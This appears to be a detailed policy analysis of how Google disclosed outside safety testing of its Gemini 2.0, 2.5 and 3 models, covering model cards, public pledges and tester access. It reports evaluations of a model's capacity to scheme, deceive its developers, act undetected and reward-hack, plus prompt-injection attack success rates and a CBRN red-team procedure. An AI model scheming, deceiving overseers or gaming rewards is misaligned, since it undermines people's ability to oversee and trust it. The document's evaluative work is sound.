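| Risk domains | Societal, cyber and CBRN risks, possibly others | No separate information |
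| Testers | Academia, civil society and commercial organisations; no names | No separate information |
| Selection and payment | Chosen for expertise and paid | No separate information |
| Access | Black-box, by chat and API, with adjustable filters; no fine-tuning | No separate information |
| Findings | Complaints about representation, nothing important on CBRN, marginal cyber gains | None |
| Google's response | Severity ratings; no reported change to the model | No separate information |

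### What a reader could know in February 2025

In February 2025, only general statements were available about whether outsiders had tested Gemini 2.0. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published that month, says that internal and external teams red-team the company's AI systems. It adds that Google's staff "can also" use trusted outside groups, who get secure access to models according to their expertise. Neither statement ties a test to a particular model. The report also says that Google publishes model cards for its most capable models, but the two Gemini 2.0 cards on Google's list are both dated April.

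Google described outside testing for 2.0 Pro but not for 2.0 Flash, the only one of the three models it had released in full. It had earlier described such testing for Ultra and, in more detail, for 1.5 Pro, so a reader could reasonably have expected the same for 2.0.

The missing test of 2.0 Flash is troubling because Flash models were no longer weak. By Google's own figures, 2.0 Flash scored higher than 1.5 Pro on most of the benchmarks in the card, including a broad test of knowledge (77.6% against 75.8%) and one of mathematics (90.9% against 86.5%), though it scored lower on long inputs. Google had paid outsiders to spend weeks testing 1.5 Pro, but a year later it released 2.0 Flash without putting it through the same programme.

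This also seems inconsistent with the White House commitments, in which Google promised external red teaming for every major release they covered. They probably covered Flash, since Google rated it above 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks and had rated 1.5 Pro above Ultra. Google might answer that trusted testers had red-teamed Flash outside the programme. The commitments are worded loosely enough to allow that, but Google mentions no such testing in Flash's model card.

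## Gemini 2.5 Pro: the late model card and the dispute over who tested it

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after 2.0 Pro, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card or other safety document that day. Over the next five months, journalists, campaigners and British parliamentarians tried to find out who outside the company had tested the model. Google didn't answer at first, then referred to testers without naming them, and at the end of August gave a magazine four names.

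### A release without a model card

Within days of the launch, Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, called it "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement. Its main worry was that nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities at all. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google was advertising its model as better than theirs.

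Google gave its first explanation to Fortune on 2 April. A spokesperson said that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a safety report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google runs both kinds of test itself. The word "including" means there could also have been outside tests, but Google was under criticism and would have had good reason to mention them.

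The two reporters had also asked whether Google had submitted the model to the US AI Safety Institute or to UK AISI, which had evaluated earlier generations of Gemini. The spokesperson's statement did not address the question. Google had still not published a model card when the article appeared on 9 April.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model card was missing because the release was "experimental". According to TIME's later summary of this explanation, Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model, and then publishes a card when it launches the production version. Doshi also said that Google had already run its safety tests.

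On 22 April, Google filed a report with the OECD (2025) under a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries had agreed in 2023. The report describes the company's usual release stages as internal testing, then trusted outside testers, then a small portion of its users. But according to TIME, Google had opened 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days before Doshi spoke, saying that it wanted to reach more people "asap".

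### The card of 16 April

The first *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out 22 days after the model's release. By then Google was calling the model a "preview" rather than "experimental", but it was still the March version. The "experimental" label may explain why Google published the card when it did, but it isn't evidence of how risky the model was in the meantime.

The card closely resembles the one for 2.0 Flash, which Google had published a day earlier. It lists much the same kinds of internal tests, mentions no outside testers, and gives no results from the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations. Its only safety figures come from automated tests of things like content violations and the tone of refusals. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

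Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". He suggested two explanations for the missing results, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google might not have finished its safety testing by mid-April, or it might have finished but adopted a policy of holding back results until the model reached all users.

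Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston also worried that, under that policy, Google might never publish separate results for versions fine-tuned for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

### What the updated card disclosed about outside tests

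On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results under the Frontier Safety Framework and, for the first time, a reference to "third party external testers". It revised the card again on 9 May to cover a new version of the model, called 05-06 after its date. The table shows what the May revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) contains on each of the framework's four risk domains. The last domain, deceptive alignment, covers the risk that a model hides its aims and undermines human control.

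| Risk domain | Outside testing | Outside material in Google's own tests | Google's verdict on the March version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | By "third party external testers", who cover chemistry among other subjects; no names, dates or results | Multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks | CCL not reached |
| Cybersecurity | None mentioned | 50 challenges from an external vendor | Alert threshold reached for one CCL; neither CCL reached |
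| Machine-learning research | None mentioned | RE-Bench tasks and METR's scoring method | Neither CCL reached |
| Deceptive alignment | None mentioned | None mentioned | Neither CCL reached |

The disclosure consists of two short passages in the CBRN section. In the first, Google writes that it performs CBRN evaluations "internally and via third party external testers" and that it will "report solely on internal evaluations". This describes a general practice. Google does not specify which version of 2.5 Pro the external testers had, or when.

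The second passage concerns chemical weapons. In Google's main qualitative test, experts in the field judge answers to open-ended questions about the steps towards an attack. Google ran this test for biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not for chemical ones. For those, it noted that its outside testers "include chemistry in their assessments", but it withheld their results. The published evidence on chemistry therefore consists of scores on multiple-choice questions, which Google says test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm.

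The card reports no outside cyber test. This gap matters more than those in the other two domains because 2.5 Pro came closest to a CCL in cybersecurity. It reached the alert threshold for giving attackers significant help, and Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the CCL itself. This looks like a case where version 2.0 of the framework allows extra outside evaluators, but the card's response plan includes only more frequent testing and faster work on mitigations.

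Google tested the 05-06 version less thoroughly than the March one. It repeated some of the cyber tests and checked child safety, then inferred from the March results that the new version was unlikely to reach a CCL in the other domains. It reported no outside test of the new version. Google DeepMind announced on its developer blog that the model name 03-25 now pointed to 05-06, so a researcher who used that name to repeat an earlier test would have been testing the newer version.

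The two cards also show that a company's safety scores can depend heavily on its choice of test. In the April card, 2.5 Pro's rate of content violations in text was 3.6 percentage points lower than that of 1.5 Pro 002. In the May card, the gap for the same March version was 7.0 points. For replies to images, the improvement shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8. Google said that it had improved its evaluations and that readers should not compare the figures with those in earlier cards. That is a fair explanation, but readers had no outside results to compare them with instead.

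### The parliamentarians' letter

The campaign group PauseAI took up the matter in the spring. It set out its case on a web page, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, where it also announced a protest for 30 June. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, then organised an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), and released it on 29 August, signed by 60 parliamentarians. The online copy now lists 63, including some from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights, were among the signatories.

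The signatories accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They cited three promises:

- to test models before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate"
- to be open with the public about the testing
- to explain how outsiders such as governments take part (commitment VIII)

As evidence, they pointed out that Google released the model without a safety report, that the "minimal" card published a month later gave no substantive detail on outside evaluations, and that Google had "refused to confirm" to journalists whether bodies such as UK AISI had taken part. They also rejected the defence that the model was "experimental", arguing that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it.

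The letter describes the model card imprecisely. The card that came out after about a month was the 17-page version, which is hard to call "minimal" because it has detailed results in four risk domains. The word suits the first card better, but Google published that one after three weeks. The complaint about outside evaluations holds for both cards. PauseAI's background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, gives the right dates and makes a more careful accusation. It argues that Google broke the "spirit" of commitment I, on assessing risks, and "explicitly" broke commitment VIII.

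The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public gets access, and to publish a timetable for its future safety reports. They also asked it to disclose, for every release, which government agencies and independent organisations tested the model and exactly when.

### Google's replies in August

Google DeepMind told TIME and Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul commitments. A spokesperson said that its models go through "rigorous safety checks", some of them by UK AISI and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Fortune's report, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), names no testers besides UK AISI.

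A spokesperson gave TIME more detail, saying that Google had shared 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and a "diverse group of external experts", including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. UK AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March. TIME does not report when the three firms received it, or what any of the four organisations tested or found.

Apollo Research is best known for testing whether AI models deceive the people who run them, and Dreadnode for work on AI and hacking. If they kept to their specialities, they worked in domains where the May card mentions no outside testing. Google may have left their work out of the card, or they may have started after 9 May. Google named the same three firms on its website that December, in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), but only as partners who test its models in general, including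 Gemini 3.

These replies met part of the signatories' third demand. Neither article reports a timetable for future safety reports or a new definition of deployment. It also remained unclear whether Google had broken a pledge. The answer depends on the complaint, because publishing late, not naming testers and giving them the model after release fall under different pledges.

### Late publication

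Google published the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late, 22 days after the model's release. It published the results under the Frontier Safety Framework 34 days after the release.

Google had made three pledges relevant to the late model card. In the White House commitments, it promised a report on every significant release in scope, which almost certainly included 2.5 Pro, since Google advertised the model as stronger than its rivals. Under the G7 code and again in Seoul, it promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. None of the three pledges sets a deadline, so on a literal reading Google kept them by publishing.

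The critics have the better argument about the purpose of these promises. People who hear that a company will report on its new models will assume the reports will come out around the time of release, when they are deciding whether to use the models. Google could have stated a period, such as two months, when it signed.

Still, a short delay has some merit, because staff who had to publish on launch day might rush the evaluations or neglect more urgent safety work to write them up. Waiting a few weeks for the report does limited harm if the company finished its tests before the launch.

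Other companies also published late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. Google eventually published more than some of its rivals, including the unwelcome result on cybersecurity. Singling Google out may therefore seem unfair, though the comparison doesn't settle whether the company kept its word. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind's headquarters were close by, in London.

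### Unnamed testers

For four months after the April update, the public knew that Google used outside testers for CBRN risks but not who they were. No pledge requires Google to name the companies it hires. Commitment VIII specifically mentions governments, but under it, a company could still describe a government's role without naming the agency.

Google's best defence is its report to the OECD, which appeared six days before the card update and is missing from PauseAI's timeline. In the report, Google describes in general terms how independent groups evaluate its frontier models. It gives the example of Gemini 1.5, whose testers included "a government body". This largely settles whether a government had tested that model, which was unclear from the types of tester Google listed in 2024.

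Commitment VIII doesn't clearly require a new explanation for every release. If a general account is enough, Google had given one by 22 April, and PauseAI's word "explicitly" is too strong.

But the example in that account was a model more than a year old, so it did not show whether any government had tested 2.5 Pro, which was what Fortune had asked. Google could have answered in one sentence, even if the answer was "not yet". That may well have been true in early April, since UK AISI received the model only after the release, and it would have been awkward to admit. By not replying, Google acted against the purpose of commitment VIII, whether or not it broke the wording.

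The Seoul exception for sensitive information could hardly cover the testers' names, since Google gave all four to TIME in August. It could more plausibly cover their results, at least for chemical and biological weapons, though Google had safely summarised its own CBRN results.

Google seems not to have answered the American part of Fortune's question. The United States is Google's home government under the Seoul commitments, so its institute was the more obvious one to involve, but Google mentioned no American agency in its August statements.

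### Testing after release

The parliamentarians did not mention that UK AISI received the model late, because this became public only in TIME's article about their letter. The delay is arguably more serious than the problems they did raise, since late testing cannot stop or postpone a launch, whereas a late report leaves the public uninformed for a few weeks.

Even so, it doesn't clearly break commitment I. The letter paraphrases the commitment as a promise to test models before deployment with outside input. The original separates assessment before deployment from the use of outside evaluations, and qualifies only the second with "as appropriate". Google could meet the first part with internal tests alone, and it says it ran such tests before the release. PauseAI's claim that Google broke the spirit of the commitment is fair, but the wording doesn't support a much stronger claim.

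Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis may have had the model before 25 March, although some critics concluded that nobody outside Google did. If any of them did, their work could count towards the external red teaming that Google had promised the White House for major releases, but outsiders can't check this without dates for the testing.

A later statement by Google seems to support its side of the dispute but does little to settle whether outside groups tested 2.5 Pro before its public release. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on openness, Google wrote that its outside groups test early versions of 2.5 Pro and get access "before the model is generally available". However, Google did not call 2.5 Pro generally available until June, nearly three months after the public could first use it. An organisation that received the model in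 April would therefore have had it before general availability but after its public release. Stanford gave Google no point for this answer because Google did not disclose how many outsiders had special access.

The timing of Google's own tests for severe risks is also uncertain, which is more directly relevant to commitment I. The statement of 2 April mentions development and assurance evaluations but not those under the Frontier Safety Framework. The April card lists the framework evaluations among the work "held prior to release", but because the card covers the preview, "release" could mean 25 March or the later start of the preview. Google dropped the phrase from the May card, perhaps only for style.

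In the May card, Google also bases its confidence on its evaluations of Gemini 2.0, which had indicated that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. Google assumes that if one model stays under an alert threshold, models built before the next round of tests will not reach the CCL. The assumption held for 2.5 Pro, which crossed one alert threshold but reached no CCL. But if Google relied on this reasoning in March, it released its most capable model based on tests of the previous one. No outsider is known to have checked the prediction before the launch.

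Outside tests are still useful after a launch because Google runs 2.5 Pro on its own servers and can add a filter, replace the model or withdraw it if a tester finds a serious fault. Google replaced the March version within six weeks, though it told developers the reason was better coding and more reliable use of software tools.

The late access was a step back for UK AISI, which in February 2024 had reportedly been able to use Gemini models before the public could. Isaac and Larter write that Google has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models, but they do not say at what stage of a model's release the institute gets access. It is also unclear what Google gave the institute for 2.5 Pro. The public could already use the model by then, so sharing it would have added little unless the institute also got something more, such as a version with the safety filters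 turned off.

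## Gemini 2.5: what the June 2025 technical report disclosed

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available on 17 June 2025, twelve weeks after the public could first use it. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the whole family, came out the same month. Section 5.8, on external safety testing, runs to about three pages, compared with two short passages in the May model card. Google describes how outsiders tested 2.5 Pro in each risk domain and reports a finding for most of the tests, but it doesn't name the testers or give numbers for any of the findings.

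### Why outsiders tested Pro and not Flash

As a rule of thumb, Google reserves its External Safety Testing Program for the strongest Gemini models, those that show "the largest capability jumps". By June 2025 the program had reviewed 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Pro, but no Flash model. Google first disclosed the 2.0 Pro review in that month's technical report.

The rule makes sense for severe risks. Expert testers are scarce, and if the strongest model can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker one from the same family probably can't either. Google applies the same reasoning to its own tests. Its *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), revised on 26 June, relies on the Frontier Safety Framework results for 2.5 Pro because Flash is less capable.

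Flash nearly matched Pro on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Google reports 82.8% for 2.5 Flash and 83.0% for the version of Pro that external testers examined. The gap was wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test of expert knowledge, where Flash scored 11.0% and Pro 17.8%. Flash had also improved greatly on GPQA, from 60.1% for 2.0 Flash, though the older model answered without a reasoning step. A rule that based external testing on capability jumps could have covered Flash too.

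The rule works less well for risks that don't rise with capability, such as indirect prompt injection, an attack hidden in material the model reads. In its own tests, Google used three automated methods to find attacks, then measured how often each method's best attack made a model leak sensitive information across 500 scenarios.

| Attack method | 2.5 Pro | 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 61.4% | 40.8% |
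| Beam Search | 63.8% | 4.2% |
| TAP | 30.8% | 53.6% |

Flash resisted two of the three attack methods better than Pro did, but it resisted the third much worse. External testers checked Pro for this weakness, but their results would not reliably predict how Flash performs.

### What access the testers had

The outside groups tested 2.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" through AI Studio, Google's website for developers. They had black-box access and could turn the safety filters down or off, "in line with what is available on AI Studio", so they apparently had the same filter settings as any other developer. They used the Preview 05-06 version, which Google DeepMind had released on 6 May, so any developer could have run many of the same tests without an invitation from Google.

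A comparison of eight AI companies from November 2025 gives some of the missing detail. The Future of Life Institute compiled it from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and set the results beside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For Google it records these terms:

- The longest continuous access lasted more than three weeks and at most five.
- Testers could send more queries than the public or business customers, up to a limit that depended on the test.
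- Google neither logged nor kept their inputs and outputs, though testers shared prompts and replies with Google where they had agreed to.

These terms were probably the main advantage the groups had over ordinary developers. An automated test with tens of thousands of prompts needs a high usage limit, and confidentiality keeps the test questions out of later models' training data.

Google gave outside testers shallower access than some of its competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai had each given an outside evaluator a "helpful-only" or base model, which has no training to refuse harmful requests. Google's testers could switch off the filters, but the model still had its refusal training. Google allowed more time than OpenAI, whose longest access for GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. The sheet has no information on outside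 testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The institute lists nine outside evaluators for GPT-5, including UK AISI and its American counterpart, and two for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Google, it notes only that the company does not name its evaluators, although Google had given four names to TIME in August. The institute also records whether Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai let evaluators publish their work, in most cases after company review, but it records nothing on this for Google. If Google's testers may not publish, readers have only Google's summary of their work.

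### From the testers' reports to Google's summary

Google chose the groups for their expertise in autonomous systems, cyber, CBRN and societal risks, and paid them for their time. The groups "included civil society and commercial organizations". The report does not mention academic groups, which Google had listed for Gemini 1.5, or any government body, although Google later said that UK AISI had tested 2.5 Pro.

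Google's April filing to the OECD (Google, 2025) gives more detail about governments, but only for Gemini 1.5. For models in general, the company repeated the guarded phrases "where appropriate" and "may use" from its Frontier Safety Framework. It also wrote that its technical reports and model cards included the results of its safety evaluations and red teaming. That was not yet true for external tests of 2.5 Pro, because the only model card then public did not mention any and the technical report came out eight weeks later.

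As with earlier models, the external groups designed their own tests and wrote their own reports. Some worked full-time and others part-time. Google's experts were available throughout so that, according to Google, its staff could understand the methods and findings.

The groups then gave Google their analyses and the raw data, including prompts and the model's replies. Google's staff read the transcripts in detail, rated the severity of the outputs under the company's own harm frameworks and safety policies, and noted whether any output crossed a CCL. The findings went to the teams that build the models and to product policy teams across Alphabet, Google's parent company. They also fed into the process for governing releases.

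Sharing the raw data lets Google reproduce a problem, check whether a tester misread a reply and look for the same fault elsewhere, which would be harder with only a written summary. But Google did not publish the severity ratings or a count of the outputs it considered serious. In the CBRN part of its framework results, it again reports "solely on internal evaluations". Its verdicts on the CCLs don't include the outside groups' opinions, so readers can't tell whether any group thought the model was closer to a CCL than Google did.

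The Future of Life Institute says that Google's own experts wrote the reports after reviewing the outputs, which seems to conflict with Google's account. The institute most likely conflated the reports, which the testers wrote independently, with the summary that Google wrote for the public.

Google says the tests helped it see "if and where mitigations were needed", but reports no changes to the model that resulted from them.

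### Deception, scheming and sabotage

One outside group tested whether 2.5 Pro could, or would, scheme, meaning secretly pursue aims its operators do not share while appearing to cooperate. Each test gave the model a goal that required deception, scheming or sabotage. The group examined the model's tendency to deceive users or developers about its actions, its ability to reason about schemes when scheming would be useful, and its ability to compromise other language models.

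The main finding that Google reports concerns the model's ability, which the group thought was "similar" to that of other models it had evaluated. Google does not identify those models. Similarity to a weak, older model would be more reassuring than similarity to the strongest rival of the time. Google gives no result for sabotage or for the model's tendency to deceive, which differs from ability because a model might be able to deceive people very well and almost never do it.

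The group also judged that 2.5 Pro was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm in the runs where it was scheming. This suggests that there were such runs, but doesn't show whether their share was 2% or 80%. Even a high share would not mean that the model schemes unprompted in ordinary use, because the tests gave it goals that called for scheming. The group thought lesser harms were possible, such as reward hacking, where a model meets a task's measure of success without doing what the user wanted.

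Google presents its own tests of deceptive alignment as complementary evidence. The model solved two of five challenges in acting without detection and two of eleven in understanding and changing its own situation. A model that understands so little about its situation would struggle to carry out a scheme, so Google's results are consistent with those of the external testers. But Google tested the March version of the model, and the external testers used the May version.

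### Cyberattacks and prompt injection

Outside testers examined how much Gemini 2.5 Pro could help an attacker find and exploit software flaws, manipulate people, and plan an attack. They also examined whether it could speed up slow or repetitive parts of an operation, letting the attacker hit more targets. Google calls the first kind of help "capability uplift" and the second "throughput uplift".

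The testers built virtual networks that imitated a company's systems, installed software with realistic flaws, and simulated the behaviour of users an attacker might try to fool. They added noisy data, incomplete information and active defences. These tests were closer to a real attack than the exercises in Google's main internal suite, where a model breaks into a simulated server to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Google admits that two sets of those exercises had become too easy and a third was still too hard, so they were of little use for comparing 2.5 with earlier models.

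Google reports in one sentence that the realistic outside test found 2.5 Pro to be "a capable model for cybersecurity tasks", with a marked increase in ability over 1.5 Pro. Google doesn't give the number of tasks, the success rate or any comparison with human attackers. It does give scores for its newer internal benchmark, on which the model solved 7 of 8 easy challenges, 14 of 28 medium ones and 6 of 12 hard ones.

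The missing figures matter because cybersecurity was the domain where 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold. The relevant CCL is help that cuts the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. Testers who had measured throughput uplift might have had evidence about that reduction, since an attacker who works faster spends less on each target. Google doesn't disclose whether the testers thought the model was close to a tenfold saving.

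Google describes how testers examined indirect prompt injection but doesn't report what they found. Testers probed weaknesses in function calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. They looked for differences in protection between security measures, and for domains where attackers took control of the model more often. Google says only that it continues to develop how it monitors and measures its models' resilience. It had published its own success rates for attacks on the same model, so secrecy is unlikely to explain why it left out a general result here.

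### The chemical and biological exercise, step by step

The outside test of chemical and biological risks is the one that Google describes most fully. An external group ran it as a role-play:

1. The group writes a scenario modelled on an existing threat environment. It sets a well-defined mission and limits the time and resources available.
2. A team of experts, for example in biology, chemistry and logistics, plays the people who want to carry out the mission.
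3. The team questions the model to get the most useful information it can.
4. From the answers, the team puts together a plan that has to fit within the limits.
5. The group grades the plan for scientific feasibility and for logistical feasibility.
6. Google follows up on anything that warrants further investigation.

The external researchers found that 2.5 Pro gave detailed information in some scenarios and was often accurate about experiments and problem solving. However, the steps it gave were "too broad and high level to enable a malicious actor".

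A multiple-choice test measures whether a model knows separate facts, but an attacker needs a complete plan, with steps that work together and materials they can obtain in time. This method can assess such a plan, and grading the logistics separately can expose one that is scientifically sound but impossible to carry out with the resources in the scenario. Experts also know which questions to ask and can tell a useful answer from one that only sounds plausible, so if they couldn't get specific steps out of the model, a beginner with the same access would probably do no better.

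As Google describes it, the exercise can't show uplift, because Google mentions no second team working without the model. If a plan made with the model scored four out of ten, the model added nothing if a team with only a search engine also scored four, but helped a great deal if that team scored one, even though neither plan would work. The result is also harder to interpret because the experts can fill gaps in the model's answers with their own knowledge, whereas the CCL is about help for people with few resources.

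It is also unclear whether the steps were too broad because the model lacked detailed knowledge or because its safety training kept its answers general. Google's testers had no helpful-only model they could use to tell which.

Words like "some" and "often" are also vague. Google doesn't report how many scenarios the group ran, what grades the plans received or who graded them. The model might have failed clearly in all of twenty scenarios or narrowly in all of three.

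This exercise is still the best published evidence on chemistry, and it produced a kind of result that Google had withheld from the May card. But the finding covers chemistry and biology together, so it would not show whether a model was much more useful for one than for the other.

### Radiological and nuclear risks

External testing also covered radiological and nuclear risks. One group first asked single questions across the whole chain of steps towards an attack, then held longer conversations on the topics it considered most dangerous. It judged the replies on accuracy, whether someone could act on them, and whether the information had both peaceful and harmful uses.

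Where relevant, the group also examined the model's "thought summaries", the condensed versions of its reasoning that users can see. This was sensible, since a model may refuse a request in its final answer after giving part of the information in its reasoning. In Google's internal tests of ordinary content rules, violations tended to be slightly more common when the reasoning was visible.

The group found the model's responses accurate but not technically detailed enough to act on. Google explicitly states that these tests did not measure uplift. The result is also ambiguous in the same way as the chemical and biological one.

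### Democratic harms and radicalisation

Outside researchers studying societal risks focused on radicalisation and harm to democracy, especially how malicious people might use the model. They ran structured evaluations of whether 2.5 Pro could recognise harmful inputs and how far it complied with harmful requests. Gemini 1.5's testers had complained about how that model represented people, but Google does not mention the subject for 2.5 Pro.

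Google discloses no findings in this domain, even in general terms. But it acknowledges that it had no internal evaluation matching these harms, so the outside researchers were its main source of evidence. It passed their findings to "relevant teams" for monitoring and, where necessary, mitigation.

The omission is hard to justify, since a compliance rate, or a sentence on whether the model usually refused, would not teach anyone how to cause harm. In cybersecurity and CBRN, readers can at least compare the summary of outside testing with Google's own tests, but here they have neither.

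### A version from May

The outside groups did not test the final model. Google says the program concentrated on Preview 05-06 "to capture early findings". That version came out before general availability, but the public had already been using earlier versions of 2.5 Pro for six weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the first version, 03-25 |
| 16 April | First model card, with no mention of outside testers |
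| 28 April | Revised card, which mentions outside testers for CBRN risks |
| 6 May | Google releases 05-06, the version that outsiders tested |
| 5 June | Date in the name of the next preview, 06-05 |
| 17 June | 06-05 becomes the generally available model |
| 19 June | Last day of access to 05-06 |

The last two dates come from *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025), which announced that the final model was identical to the 06-05 preview and that Google would then switch off 05-06. After the switch-off, independent researchers could no longer repeat the outside tests on the version the groups had used.

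It is unclear why the revised April card referred to outside testers eight days before Google released 05-06, the version they are supposed to have tested. Google may have been describing its usual practice, with no test of 2.5 Pro yet under way. The groups may have received 05-06 before its release. Or some of them may have tested the March version first, which would fit Google's wording that the program "focused" on 05-06, although Google reports no findings from such a test.

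The Future of Life Institute calls the testers' access "pre-deployment", but deployment could mean either the release of 05-06 on 6 May or general availability on 17 June. If it meant 6 May, a group with more than three weeks of access must have started by mid-April, which would explain the April card. But Google DeepMind brought the release of 05-06 forward by a couple of weeks, so a finished copy may not have existed that early. Google more likely counts general availability as deployment, and the six weeks between the two dates would have been enough time for the testing.

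On that reading, the findings arrived too late to affect the March or May release. Google would also have had little time to use them in the final version, because a group that started on 6 May and had the model for more than three weeks would have finished after 27 May, at most nine days before the 06-05 preview. Google could still have added filters or postponed general availability.

The choice of version matters more if the model changed much in a month, and there are signs that it improved at hacking. In May, Google reported that 05-06 had solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in its newer cyber benchmark. In June, it reported 6 solved for versions "up to" 06-05. The comparison is rough because Google may have allowed more attempts in the later tests. Still, the version outsiders examined may have been weaker in the domain closest to a CCL.

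Early testing gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. A short repeat test on the final version would have kept that benefit and shown whether the findings still held. OpenAI came closer to this with GPT-5, giving outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google's findings probably carry over to the final version in broad terms, but without scores, nobody outside the company can tell how much margin there was when the model improved.

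### Outside testing in the other Gemini 2.5 cards

Google published separate cards for the other models in the family. Only one of the four below reports outside safety testing.

| Model | Date of card | Outside safety testing | Google's basis for its position on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | 26 June 2025 | No mention | Results for 2.5 Pro |
| 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22 July 2025 | No mention | Results for 2.5 Pro |
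| 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Interim results for CBRN and cyber; deceptive alignment unfinished | Full internal evaluation |
| 2.5 Computer Use | 7 October 2025 | No mention | No assessment, as Google considers the model out of scope |

The argument from 2.5 Pro is stronger for Flash-Lite than for Flash. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) reports that Flash-Lite scores at most 66.7% on GPQA Diamond, well below Pro.

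Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Deep Think differed so much from earlier 2.5 models that Google reran its full set of evaluations. The model reached the alert threshold for CBRN risks, and Google could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL. Google released it with extra safeguards, including monitoring for misuse.

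The outside groups' interim CBRN results for Deep Think were less reassuring than those for 2.5 Pro. The groups found that the model showed "specific and sometimes actionable technical capability" and planned better. It also made mistakes and contradicted itself in ways that only an expert would notice. These errors would hinder a beginner, who could follow a wrong step without realising it. In earlier tests, the groups had concluded that Gemini models could not turn knowledge into complete, error-free protocols. Google saw some increase in capability in Deep Think, with similar limitations.

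Interim outside results showed cybersecurity abilities similar to those of previous models. Outside testing for deceptive alignment was "still ongoing" when the card came out, so Google relied on internal evaluations to conclude that the model had not reached that CCL. Google promised further outside testing in all three domains. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's list still dated the Deep Think card 1 August 2025, so Google has apparently never updated the card with final results.

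Outsiders more visibly influenced the assessment of Deep Think through a separate exercise. Google had eight internal and seven external experts red-team specific CBRN scenarios. It asked them how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success, and how much time it would save, compared with searching the web. They estimated "substantial uplift" in some parts of the process. Google cites this exercise, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason it concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

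Google organised this exercise and its own staff made up more than half of the panel, so it was not strictly external testing. Expert estimates are also weaker evidence than a trial with a comparison group. Still, Google disclosed how many outsiders took part, what it asked them and how their answers affected its decision, details that are missing from section 5.8.

In the same card, Google compares the work of its independent groups to "an external audit". The comparison is generous, because financial auditors sign an opinion that shareholders can read, while Google's testers are anonymous and the public reads their findings in Google's words. Outside reviewers have struggled to find even that much. The *Gemini* entry in the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, uses the 2.5 Pro results for internal evaluations, but under third-party testing it records only a statement that unnamed "external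 raters" red-team the Gemini app.

Computer Use is a version of 2.5 Pro trained further to operate a web browser by clicking and typing. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) relies on the safety evaluations of 2.5 Pro and adds internal red teaming. An outside company, Browserbase, tested how well the model completed web tasks, not its safety. Google considers the model outside the scope of its Frontier Safety Framework because the model can only control browsers and mobile interfaces.

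That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it doesn't address malicious instructions hidden in websites, the danger that Google itself lists for this model. Such instructions could make a model that controls a browser send a message or buy something, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot might. Google added safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm risky actions. But the only outside test of prompt injection that it has reported for the 2.5 family was on the May preview of 2.5 Pro, before the extra training to use a browser.

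## Gemini 3 Pro: outside findings reported domain by domain

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and published its safety documents the same month. That was quicker than for 2.5 Pro, whose first results under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) came out 34 days after the model. Google also moved its account of outside testing to the FSF report, and the Google DeepMind model card only links to that report.

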